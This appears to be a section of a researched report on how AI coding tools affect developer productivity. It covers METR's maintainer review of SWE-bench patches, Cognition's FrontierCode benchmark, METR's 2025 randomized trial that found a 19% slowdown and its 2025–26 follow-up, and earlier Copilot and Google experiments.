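METR (2026) followed this with a bigger study of SWE-bench Verified itself. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI patches as if deciding whether to merge them. Five models had written the patches, from a mid-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. All but 31 had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch.

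Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

The automatic tests passed a little over half of all the models' attempts. The maintainers would have merged a little over a fifth of the attempts, or about a third after the adjustment. On average, the adjusted score was 24 percentage points below the score from the automatic tests. According to METR's summary, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the passing patches.

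When maintainers rejected a patch, they chose among three main reasons: it did not properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or it was wordy or ignored the project's standards. Newer models tended to fail for less serious reasons. Claude 4 Opus was barely more likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to have a patch accepted, but many of its failures had shifted from failing the tests to falling short only on code quality. GPT-5 was weaker than the Claude models on quality.

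METR told the maintainers in the study to overlook missing tests, which favored the models. But the models were also at a disadvantage, because they got one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually gets comments and a second try. METR thinks better prompting would fix many of the quality problems, and does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on what agents can do.

It is less clear whether the gap was growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, which is no real evidence of a trend.

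### Scoring for mergeability

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to build maintainers' standards into an automatic score. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks written by more than 20 open-source developers, who each spent over 40 hours per task. The developers listed the faults that would make them refuse a patch, and any patch with one of those faults scores zero. Other patches are scored on the weighted criteria they meet. Programs check most of the criteria, including whether the agent's own tests fail on the old code, as useful tests should. A language model judges style.

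One FrontierCode task is to write a single function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is identical today, but if a maintainer later changes where warnings go, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another. No test of present behaviour would catch this flaw, which is grounds for rejecting the code under FrontierCode's grading.

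In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 50 hardest tasks, at 13.4%. The Decoder reported 29.3% for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released the same month. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October, with larger changes and 43% more criteria that can rule a patch out. The new version also tests whether the agent fixes a bug both where the issue describes it and in neighbouring code that has the same bug.

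The table combines these results with R&D World's figures and those in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026).

| Benchmark | Best score | Model | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 92.8% | SWE-2 | September 2026 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 74.1% | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 |
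| Terminal-Bench 4 | 57.9% | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 |
| FrontierCode 1.1, 100 hardest tasks | 54.6% | Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 45.5% | Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 |

These scores predate Claude Fable 5.2. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that the model set new highs on several outside benchmarks in November.

A low score can reflect harder programming or vaguer instructions, and the newer benchmarks differ in how detailed their instructions are. Cognition quotes a Terminal-Bench 4 task that asks for a faster replacement for part of a Python library for graphs (networks of linked points). The prompt lists the cases to handle, describes the hidden checks and requires a speed-up of at least 5,000 times. Apart from its size, the task resembles a contest problem. FrontierCode's prompts are short, and the agent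 has to work out from the surrounding code what the maintainer would want.

Cognition, which makes FrontierCode, also sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in how people measure such agents. However, the move from FrontierCode 1.1 to 2.0 did not help Cognition's own model, SWE-2, whose score fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, a much steeper drop than Opus 5.5's.

### Work with nobody beside the AI

METR's study gives the best available estimate of how much the automatic tests miss. About 40% of the models' apparent successes on SWE-bench Verified failed maintainers' review, after allowing for the reviewers' inconsistency. The estimate covers small fixes (about 17 changed lines in the human versions) and models from 2024 and 2025. FrontierCode suggests a sizeable gap between passing tests and passing review remained in late 2026, but its tasks are different and harder, so subtracting its scores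 from SWE-bench's would not measure that gap.

Even a perfect measure of mergeability would not settle how AI affects a developer's time, which also depends on how long it takes to deal with rejected patches. In the earlier example, a task takes 60 minutes by hand, and the developer spends 35 minutes explaining it to an AI and checking the result. If a third of the patches are mergeable and the developer redoes the rest by hand, the average is 75 minutes, which is slower than working without AI. If a rejected patch needs only ten minutes of repair, the average drops to about 42 minutes, even though the AI's score is the same.

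METR also asked the maintainers how close each patch was to being mergeable, and their answers give some indication of which case is more realistic. Together with their decisions, these ratings suggest that about a third of the patches that passed the tests but were rejected were at least 80% of the way there. The other two thirds needed more work, and a developer would first have to find out which kind of patch they had been given. Measuring how long this takes requires timing developers at work on their own projects, with and without the tools.

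## The 2025 trial that found experienced developers slower

Between February and June 2025, Becker and colleagues timed 16 open-source developers on 246 tasks from their own projects in a randomized controlled trial, which assigns tasks or people at random to work with or without AI. Most earlier studies had set developers artificial exercises, such as building a basic web server, or counted output such as pull requests, which can rise without productivity improving. METR ran the trial to learn how long real work takes, partly because a large speed-up of skilled developers could be an early sign that AI is accelerating AI research.

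### Assigning tasks by chance

METR recruited developers through professional networks, online forums and the profiles of active contributors on GitHub, a site that hosts open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years and made about 1,500 commits (saved changes). The projects included scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; GHC, a compiler for the Haskell language; and jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript.

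Each developer listed bug fixes, new features and other jobs they already wanted to do, and split the larger ones into tasks of two hours or less where possible. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on the task. Developers could use AI on 136 tasks and not on the other 110.

On the tasks that allowed AI, developers could use any tool, or none if they thought it would not help. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and an agent that can search files, edit them and run commands. They mainly ran it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR supplied the subscriptions and gave each developer a short live training session. On the other tasks, developers could use search engines but not generative AI.

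Developers reported their own working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for but not time spent waiting for review. They also recorded their screens, and the researchers labelled 143 hours of video in steps of about ten seconds. The recordings showed that developers used AI in three of 54 tasks where it was forbidden, at least once apparently by accident, and did not use it in about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed. Both deviations made the two groups of tasks more alike, so they probably reduced the measured effect slightly.

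METR paid developers $150 an hour. Hourly pay gives developers no reason to hurry, but the rate was the same with and without AI. Becker and colleagues decided against a bonus for each finished task because it could have encouraged developers to split up tasks or lower their standards.

### From completion times to a percentage

A few very long tasks can dominate an average, so the researchers worked with the logarithm of each completion time. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling counts the same whether a task goes from ten minutes to twenty or from two hours to four. Their model was

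log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

Here T is the time the task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The constants α and δ describe how actual times usually relate to forecasts, and ε is the remaining variation. The percentage change in time due to AI is e^β − 1.

In a small example, two tasks done without AI take exactly as long as forecast. Two more tasks, forecast to take 60 and 120 minutes without AI, take 96 and 108 minutes with it, or 1.6 and 0.9 times the forecasts. The natural logarithms of 1.6 and 0.9 are about 0.47 and −0.11, which average 0.18. If actual times are otherwise proportional to forecasts (δ = 1), then β is 0.18 and AI makes tasks take 20% longer. This estimate is higher than the 13% rise in total time on the two AI tasks, from 180 minutes to 204, because the model gives the short task as much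 weight as the long one.

In the trial, β was about 0.17, which gives the 19% slowdown. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a 2% slowdown to a 39% slowdown (METR, 2026).

The model uses the forecasts to adjust for a chance difference in difficulty between the two groups of tasks. The tasks that allowed AI were slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the others. Comparing average times without this adjustment gives a slowdown of 34%. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, reanalyses the same data and finds that AI increased developers' hours by 24%. It argues that a headline figure should be reported with the summary statistic used. The size of the effect depends on the method, but these methods all show a slowdown.

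| Way of measuring | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, adjusted for forecasts | +19% |
| Average times, unadjusted | +34% |
| Hours spent, in *Counting the Bandages* | +24% |
| Without 25 early tasks that METR assigned by another method | +20% |
| Only developers who left no assigned task unfinished | +21% |
| Only developers with comparable editors in both conditions | +24% |
| Length of screen recordings, where available, in place of reported times | +25% |
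| Extreme assumptions about tasks nobody had reviewed yet | +14% to +23% |

The researchers estimated that three quarters of the developers were slower with AI and a quarter were faster, though the estimate for each developer is based on few tasks.

### What developers and experts expected

Before starting, developers forecast that AI would cut their completion times by 24%. Afterward, they believed it had cut them by 20%. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and paid them for accuracy. These forecasters knew which projects were in the trial and how much AI experience the developers had. The table applies each group's average to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

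| Source of the estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers were reasonably good at judging how long a task would take. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it. They also ranked tasks fairly well by how much AI would help, though they were much too optimistic about all of them. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown was larger on tasks where they expected smaller savings.

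Experience with the tools did little to correct the developers' mistake. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so a developer who spent two hours on a bug with AI never saw how long it would have taken by hand. Memory is a poor substitute for that comparison, yet after the trial developers relied on it to give a single estimate for all their AI tasks. Developers' later reports of time saved require the same kind of judgment.

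Some developers may also have accepted slower work because it felt easier. One said that working with AI took less effort, though another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues doubt that a mistaken belief about speed fully explains this, and think that developers were getting something else of value from the tool.

### Why AI slowed them down

The researchers examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and nothing clear either way for the other ten. They present this analysis as suggestive because splitting the 246 tasks into smaller groups makes the comparisons noisy.

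Misplaced optimism about AI is one of the five factors. Developers were free not to use AI on any task, so if they had known it was slowing them down, they could have stopped and lost very little. Their optimism explains why they kept using it, but something else must have made them slower.

Developers' familiarity with the code is the explanation with the best statistical support. Before the coin flip, developers rated how much experience they had with each type of task and how much of it they could do from memory. AI slowed them more on tasks they knew well and on those that needed little outside documentation, although METR collected these ratings for only the later half of the tasks. The developers' comments fit this pattern. One developer new to Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at steps such as saving a change) thought the work would have taken three more hours without AI. Another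 said an agent could not beat him on a specialized part of the code that he maintained.

The slowdown is plausible. If explaining a task to the AI and checking the result take 35 minutes, as in the earlier example, an expert who could do the task by hand in 30 minutes loses time even if the AI always succeeds.

The evidence that project size contributed to the slowdown is weaker. Developers said AI did worse in large and complicated code. One described it making odd changes elsewhere in the project, which he had to find and remove. Becker and colleagues also point out that studies reporting speed-ups used small, new programs, whereas the projects in the trial were about ten years old on average. But those studies differed in other ways too, including how well the developers knew the code.

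Old projects also accumulate unwritten rules. A maintainer may know that one strange-looking line has to stay because older data depends on it. An AI model that is given only the code lacks this information, and the developer may not think to mention it. One developer said the AI often acted like a new contributor and did not pick the right place for its edits.

Of the possible causes of the slowdown, unreliable AI output has the most direct evidence. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and had often spent time reading, testing or altering the ones they rejected. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then reverted all the changes and did the work himself. Three quarters of developers said they read every line of the code they accepted, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. In the labelled recordings, developers spent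 about 9% of their time on tasks that allowed AI reviewing and cleaning up its output.

Developers had to clean up the AI's code because their projects had high quality standards. The researchers do not list these standards as a separate factor, but a maintainer who has to meet strict rules on style, tests and documentation cannot submit code just because it runs. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that when an agent worked alone on some of the trial's tasks, its code often passed the tests but very rarely passed manual review. The developers in the trial seem to have fixed most of the AI's faults before submitting. Pull requests looked about equally good with and without AI. Changes after review took an average of 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, but this difference could be due to chance.

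Waiting for the AI took about 4% of developers' time, and the researchers list it among the factors whose effect on the slowdown was unclear. Some developers complained that large changes took minutes to generate, while one said he never waited more than about 20 seconds. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but prompting, waiting and checking the output took more time than this saved.

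### Two participants' accounts

Quentin Anthony, who contributed to GPT-NeoX, a library for training language models, was one of the developers AI sped up. His project supplied only ten tasks, five in each condition, so his result is uncertain. He told the newsletter Engineering Enablement that the trial had hardly affected his normal work and that he had used AI about as much as usual. He had expected everyone else to be faster too.

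Anthony thinks developers overestimate how much time AI saves because they enjoy using it. AI could finish some documentation, tests and routine restructuring in seconds, so developers were tempted to try it on less suitable work. Once they have spent half an hour trying to get a usable start on a difficult routine, giving up means admitting that the time was wasted. Anthony therefore limits each attempt with AI to about ten minutes. If a job takes an hour by hand, a failed attempt then raises the total to 70 minutes instead of 90 or more.

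The maintainer of jsdom had more trouble. He used Cursor's agent to write many similar tests, but the output kept breaking the project's conventions, even though the neighbouring folders were full of examples. By refining his instructions he got three or four good tests in a row, but the results eventually went wrong and he had to start a new session. He had estimated that the job would take one hour, and it took 4 hours 20 minutes.

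He warned against reading much into a single overrun, because some of his tasks without AI had also taken longer than he expected, but he found the overall slowdown believable. Without AI he had sat down and written code he knew well, while his notes on the AI tasks were full of false starts. He had enjoyed the repetitive work more with AI, because getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game, but he did not think AI made it faster.

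The two men largely agree on how AI could slow developers down. Both enjoyed using it and saw how developers could lose time trying to make it work. Anthony was more selective about when to use it, which may partly explain his better result, although ten tasks are too few to tell.

### Objections and replies

Sixteen developers is a small sample, even with 246 tasks. One developer's tasks tend to resemble each other, so fifteen of them reveal less about developers in general than one task from each of fifteen developers. *Counting the Bandages* allows for this with a method suited to small samples and gets an interval of −0.2% to +41.6%, which just includes zero. Becker and colleagues treated tasks as the unit for their main interval because they had assigned tasks to AI at random but had not chosen the developers at random. They also tried several methods that group tasks by developer, which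 gave similar or somewhat wider intervals.

The narrower interval is reasonable for judging whether AI slowed these 16 developers down. The wider one is safer for conclusions about other maintainers, and it includes the possibility that AI made no difference. Neither interval comes close to the 24% saving that developers forecast or the larger savings that experts predicted, so the evidence that people badly overestimated AI is stronger than the evidence that it slowed developers down.

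A second common complaint is that the developers had too little practice with Cursor, which 56% of them had never used before. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, suggested that the trial had mainly measured people still on a steep learning curve. He pointed to the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who was faster with AI. After the paper appeared, another participant told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed him down, and adding his tasks to the high-experience group changes the group's estimated speed-up from about 25% to roughly zero.

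Other comparisons in the trial do not favour the learning-curve explanation either. AI slowed developers who already knew Cursor about as much as those who did not, and excluding up to the first eight AI tasks from each developer made little difference. Nate Rush, a co-author of the study, told Willison that some studies reporting speed-ups had used developers with no more tool experience than these. He added that heavy users of AI may get worse at working without it, which would make AI look better in a trial without making anyone faster. Rush accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn, and the trial has almost no evidence about those.

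Developers' awareness of the experiment may also have contributed to the slowdown. Several said that taking part had sometimes led them to use AI when it was unproductive. Those who said they were experimenting with AI or using it as much as possible were slowed more than those who said they used it normally, but the researchers did not consider the difference clear.

The choice of tasks is harder to defend. Random assignment makes the comparison fair only among the tasks developers submit, and they may not want to submit a task they would dread doing without AI. One participant later said that he had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk, along with large, open-ended work that was difficult to describe in advance. This creates a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the tasks measured differ from those left out. If developers withheld the tasks on which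 AI would have helped most, the trial made AI look less useful than it was across their work as a whole.

Most participants described their tasks as ordinary work, though on the small side. Becker and colleagues argue that the effect of choosing small tasks is unclear, because short, well-defined tasks are easier for both AI and experts. This does not address whether developers deliberately withheld tasks, which the researchers could not measure. Withholding probably mattered less in early 2025 than in the follow-up trial, where METR found that 30% to 50% of developers were keeping some tasks back.

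Developers could also have dropped tasks after the coin flip rather than withholding them beforehand, but the researchers could check for that. Developers failed to finish seven tasks that forbade AI and six that allowed it. They deliberately abandoned another 24, mostly because the work proved too hard or was no longer needed, and said the ban on AI was not the reason.

While an agent works, a developer could spend the time on another task instead of waiting. The trial allowed this, but the tools of the time mostly suited working on one task at a time, and the recordings showed somewhat more idle time when AI was allowed. Waiting was too short to explain the whole slowdown. If a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, removing the 4% spent waiting leaves about 114 minutes, which is still 14% slower. The share may have been different on long tasks, because the labelled recordings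 favoured shorter ones. The jsdom maintainer thought that running several agents in parallel would bring larger gains, because one agent getting stuck would then hardly matter, but the trial provides almost no evidence on that way of working.

Becker and colleagues do not claim that their developers are typical of the profession, and they consider the result compatible with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. METR (2025) was concerned that people would conclude from the slowdown that AI tools were not useful in general. For research teams, the result is most relevant to long-standing code that its developers know well, because quick experiments in throwaway code have few of the features that seem to have caused the slowdown.

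The tools have also improved since the trial. Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, using some of the best models then available. The one they used most, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, measured against people new to the code. The trial's tasks averaged two hours for people who knew the code well, so many were probably beyond what the model could reliably do alone. A year later, the best models had horizons of around twelve hours. By February 2026, METR thought AI was likely speeding developers up more than it had in early 2025, but it could not establish by how much because of selection effects in the follow-up.

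## Other randomized experiments and the 2025–26 follow-up

Before METR's 2025 trial, three randomized experiments had found that AI helped developers, with gains ranging from about a fifth to more than half. The experiments tested tools from 2022 to 2024, most of which suggested code as a developer typed, so they are weak evidence about current agents. Comparing them with METR's result still helps explain why AI sped up some developers and slowed down others.

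### One small web server

The earliest of the three experiments took place in May and June 2022. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) describe hiring 95 freelance programmers through Upwork, an online marketplace. Each had to use JavaScript to write a toy web server, which reads the text of a request and returns the correct text in response. The researchers randomly chose who could use GitHub Copilot, which suggests lines or whole functions as a programmer types. Both groups could search the internet.

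Among those who finished, the average time was 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without, a reduction of 55.8% (confidence interval 21% to 89%). This means the Copilot group worked about 2.3 times as fast, though people often quote the result as "55.8% faster".

The exercise was much like a contest problem. The instructions listed every required response, the programmers could run twelve tests supplied with the task, and the clock stopped when their code passed all of them. The fastest earned $160 and the slowest $20. They didn't have to learn existing code or satisfy a reviewer. Copilot had also been trained on public code that includes many web servers.

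Only 35 people in each group finished, out of 45 with Copilot and 50 without. Comparing only the finishers weakens the random assignment a little, because those who gave up may have differed between the groups. On average, both groups guessed that Copilot cut the time needed by 35%, which was too low, whereas developers in METR's trial overestimated AI's benefit.

*Vibe Coding*, a review of the field, found that the 55% figure was the most repeated productivity number in the literature it covered, although the figure came from a single exercise.

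### Copilot at three companies

Copilot's measured effect on ordinary work was smaller. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Between September 2022 and December 2023, the companies gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers or teams before the rest. The researchers counted the pull requests that 4,867 developers completed each week.

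Developers were randomly assigned access to Copilot but chose whether to use it. At Microsoft, 8.5% of those offered access signed up in the first two weeks, and the share rose to 42.5% only after two reminders months later. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not would therefore understate the effect of using it. Cui and colleagues instead divided the difference in output between the two groups by the difference in use. For example, if an offer raises use by 40 percentage points and output by 10%, and affects output only by raising use, then Copilot raises the output of those who take it up by 25%.

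By this method, Copilot users completed 26% more pull requests. The standard error of 10.3 points implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was clearly different from zero. Accenture abandoned another experiment after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Including it lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

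The evidence on quality was mixed. After developers adopted Copilot, the approval rate for pull requests rose by about 10% at Microsoft, but the share of builds (attempts to compile the code) that succeeded fell by about 17% at Accenture.

Output rose by 27% to 39% among developers who were newer to Microsoft and by 8% to 13% among longer-serving developers, depending on whether the researchers counted pull requests, commits or builds. The differences between the two groups could be due to chance. Longer-serving developers were more likely to stop using Copilot after trying it, which would reduce their measured gain.

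Microsoft's experiment ended early, in April 2023, because developers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and wanted access. METR had a more serious version of this problem two years later.

*Was LLMs beweisbar leisten, und wo die Belege aufhören* (Thomas, 2026) summarizes a fourth trial, *Dear Diary* (2024), which followed 106 developers at a large software company for three weeks. Their output and working time did not change measurably, although 84% reported positive changes in their daily work. Cui and colleagues needed thousands of developers to get a standard error of ten percentage points, so a trial this small could easily have missed a 26% gain.

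### Google's test on unfamiliar code

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a summer 2024 trial in which 96 Google engineers did a more realistic task than the web server. They received an unfinished change of 474 lines across ten files, and had to add a service that logged messages from a fictional product, update the build and test files, and get every test to pass. They knew Google's systems but had never seen this code. The AI group could use code completion, a feature that adjusted pasted code to its surroundings, and another that wrote code from a plain-language instruction.

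Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 minutes for those without it. By chance, the AI group had more people who coded at least five hours a day, and they tended to finish sooner. After adjusting for this and for seniority, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 21%. The interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so AI may have had no effect.

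Paradis and colleagues think their estimate is lower than the web-server result mainly because the Upwork freelancers varied much more in skill than Google's engineers did. Companies that make AI tools helped run or analyse all three experiments, and Paradis and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias in evaluating their own company's products.

### Why the results differ

The table shows each result as the time needed for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI. The figure for the three companies is based on the assumption that 26% more pull requests in the same hours means 21% less time on each.

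| Experiment | Code | Original measure | Minutes with AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server, 2022 | new program | time | 44 (11–79) |
| Three companies, 2022–23 | usual work | pull requests per week | 79 (68–94) |
| Google, 2024 | unfamiliar existing code | time | 79 (60–103) |
| METR, early 2025 | developers' own mature projects | time | 119 (102–139) |

The pattern fits the idea that AI saves the most time when developers know the least about the code. A programmer starting from nothing can use almost any working suggestion, and an engineer reading an unfamiliar file may find AI quicker than searching. Someone who has maintained the code for five years benefits less from either kind of help. *From Determinism to Delegation*, which compares these studies, also concludes that gains concentrate on well-scoped tasks and among people with less context.

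Programming skill and familiarity with the code are easy to confuse in these trials. Peng and colleagues found that AI helped less experienced programmers somewhat more, and Cui and colleagues found the same for newer employees. At Google, AI seemed to help senior engineers slightly more, though the difference was well within chance. One explanation is that every engineer in Google's trial was new to the code, so the senior engineers were more skilled but no more familiar with it. At Microsoft, long service brings both skill and familiarity. If familiarity, rather than skill, reduces the benefit, an expert starting an unfamiliar project could still gain a lot from AI.

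The type of tool may matter as much. Developers at Microsoft accepted only about a quarter of Copilot's suggestions, but they could dismiss a bad one in a second or two. An agent can save far more time than autocomplete when it succeeds and waste far more when it fails, as some developers in METR's trial found.

Time and output also don't always change together. Cui and colleagues measured increases of 26% in pull requests, 14% in commits and 38% in builds. They note that the extra builds could reflect trial and error, with developers accepting suggestions and compiling the code to see whether it worked. Coding is also only part of a developer's job, so time saved on it may not lead to more finished work.

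In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes in research on AI coding assistants, while a typical study used about five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but no simple answer holds across settings. A meta-analysis of 29 studies, cited in *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (Li, Ye and Olowoniyi, 2026), found an average benefit of 0.33 standard deviations, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.58. If results follow a bell curve, that would move a median developer to about the 63rd percentile of those working without AI. Because the average covers such different tasks and tools, it poorly predicts the benefit for any particular team.

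### METR's second experiment

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial to see how newer AI tools had changed the results. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that it included ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories and were paid $50 an hour. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. As before, developers listed their own tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each.

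| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative number means tasks took less time. METR describes the first result as "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to mistake for a slowdown. *METR's developer productivity research*, a commentator's post, corrects claims that METR had shown an 18% productivity boost. Those claims overstate the result, since both intervals include zero and METR considers the data unreliable.

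Taken at face value, the estimates imply that a task that would take METR's original developers 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it in early 2025 and 82 minutes in the follow-up. If the two estimates were independent, the difference between them would be a little over twice its standard error, which is more than chance would usually produce. But six of the original sixteen developers were not in the follow-up, and those who returned may have chosen their tasks differently.

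The smaller effect among new developers is puzzling, because some of their projects were the small, young kind on which AI should do better. The intervals overlap so much that the difference may be noise. The developers with the most to gain may also have declined to take part.

### Why METR distrusts the figures

METR's main difficulty was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. One participant compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Participants had to give up AI on about half their tasks, and a growing share of developers refused to take part, so the trial lost the people who expected the most from AI.

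Developers who did join could still use AI on the tasks they chose by not submitting those tasks to the study. Between 30% and 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to give up AI.

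Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI reduces the time by 5% on 60 of them and by 60% on the other 40. With AI, the first group takes 57 hours and the second takes 16, for a total of 73 hours, a saving of 27%. If the developer submits only the first group to the trial, the measured saving is 5%. Recruiting more developers who choose tasks in the same way would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 27%.

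The size of the error depends on how many tasks are missing, which METR's survey does not establish. Its figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, not the share of tasks withheld. If only ten of the 100 tasks in the example were the kind that AI speeds up by 60%, the true saving would be 10.5%. METR thinks selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the error, but the missing developers may include the heaviest users of AI.

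More tasks dropped out after the assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the hardest ones, the remaining tasks would be easier, and working without AI would look faster than it was.

Agents made working time difficult to define. A task might take 60 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer might spend ten minutes giving instructions and checking the result, and work on another project for the 30 minutes in between. The time saving is 33% if the developer records all 40 minutes, but 83% if they record only the ten minutes of attention. A developer running several agents has to make this choice for every task.

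Some participants also said that AI changed the quality of their code or how many tests and documents they wrote, so the two conditions did not always produce equivalent work. Others chose different kinds of tasks to suit the agents. METR regards its estimates as probable lower bounds on the speed-up, which is reasonable given the selection effects, although the timing errors could bias the estimates in either direction.

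### Differences between tasks and developers

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), by an author writing as TFD, uses METR's published data to check whether AI's effect varied as the selection argument predicts. TFD estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save more than about an hour, and 5% on the rest. Developers therefore seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, which makes their decisions to withhold tasks more worrying. However, TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after trying alternatives, partly because it gave a larger difference.

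The estimated effect also varied between developers, reaching 25% for the one whom AI helped most. TFD then tried to guess what the trial might have found without selection, by assuming that half the tasks and half the developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable cases in the data. The steps are:

- For the tasks, average the overall 6% with a figure seven points higher (the gap between 12% and 5%), which gives 9.5%.
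- For the developers, average the top developer's 25% with a figure seven points higher, which gives 28.5%.
- Average the two results. The rounded figures give 19%, and TFD reports 20%.

TFD deliberately uses assumptions that favour AI and does not present 20% as a best guess, but the true figure could still be higher. The calculation uses the tasks developers submitted to estimate the ones they withheld. Developers had a strong reason to withhold jobs on which AI saves the most time, such as one it cuts from 20 hours to two, a 90% saving, so the data may contain hardly any of them.

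### Other ways to run the experiment

METR has proposed six alternative designs. It acknowledges the weaknesses of questionnaires and of assigning each developer to a single condition, and the other designs also have fairly clear drawbacks.

| Design | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay | more developers would accept the no-AI condition | leaves out long or open-ended work |
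| The same fixed task for everyone | developers cannot withhold tasks | the code is usually new to them |
| Each developer works entirely with or without AI | less reason to choose tasks around the coin flip | more refusals and less precise results |
| Records of ordinary work | nobody has to give up AI | heavy users and their tasks differ from others |
| Questionnaires | can cover any kind of work | people misjudge how much time AI saves |
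| Tests of agents working alone | no control group to recruit | omits the human time spent explaining and checking |

Randomizing developers rather than tasks makes estimates much less precise because some people are much faster than others. METR's first trial compared each developer's tasks with and without AI, which largely cancels those differences. With 16 developers, it had a standard error of about nine percentage points. Cui and colleagues had a slightly larger standard error with nearly 5,000 developers, partly because many people with access to Copilot did not use it.

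Fixed tasks give a clean comparison, but few projects have enough equally expert maintainers to do the same task. This matters because the slowdown in METR's first trial seems to have depended partly on developers knowing their code well. A large company might be able to find enough such maintainers by testing several members of one team on code they all maintain.

### Trials of coding agents in 2026

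A fixed-task trial published in July 2026 found that students worked faster with an agent but understood less. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. The researchers randomly assigned each student either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that supplied only short, generic examples. Both used GPT-4.1, an early-2025 model. The researchers chose a restricted chatbot rather than no AI partly because people told to work without AI often use it anyway.

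Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, and novices did about as well as stronger programmers. But the students who used the agent did much worse on questions about what their own code contained and how it behaved. All the students then had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent scored slightly higher because they started from better programs. When scores were adjusted for the quality of the first program, they did worse than the chatbot group. A trial that ends when participants submit working code would measure the early gain but not this later disadvantage.

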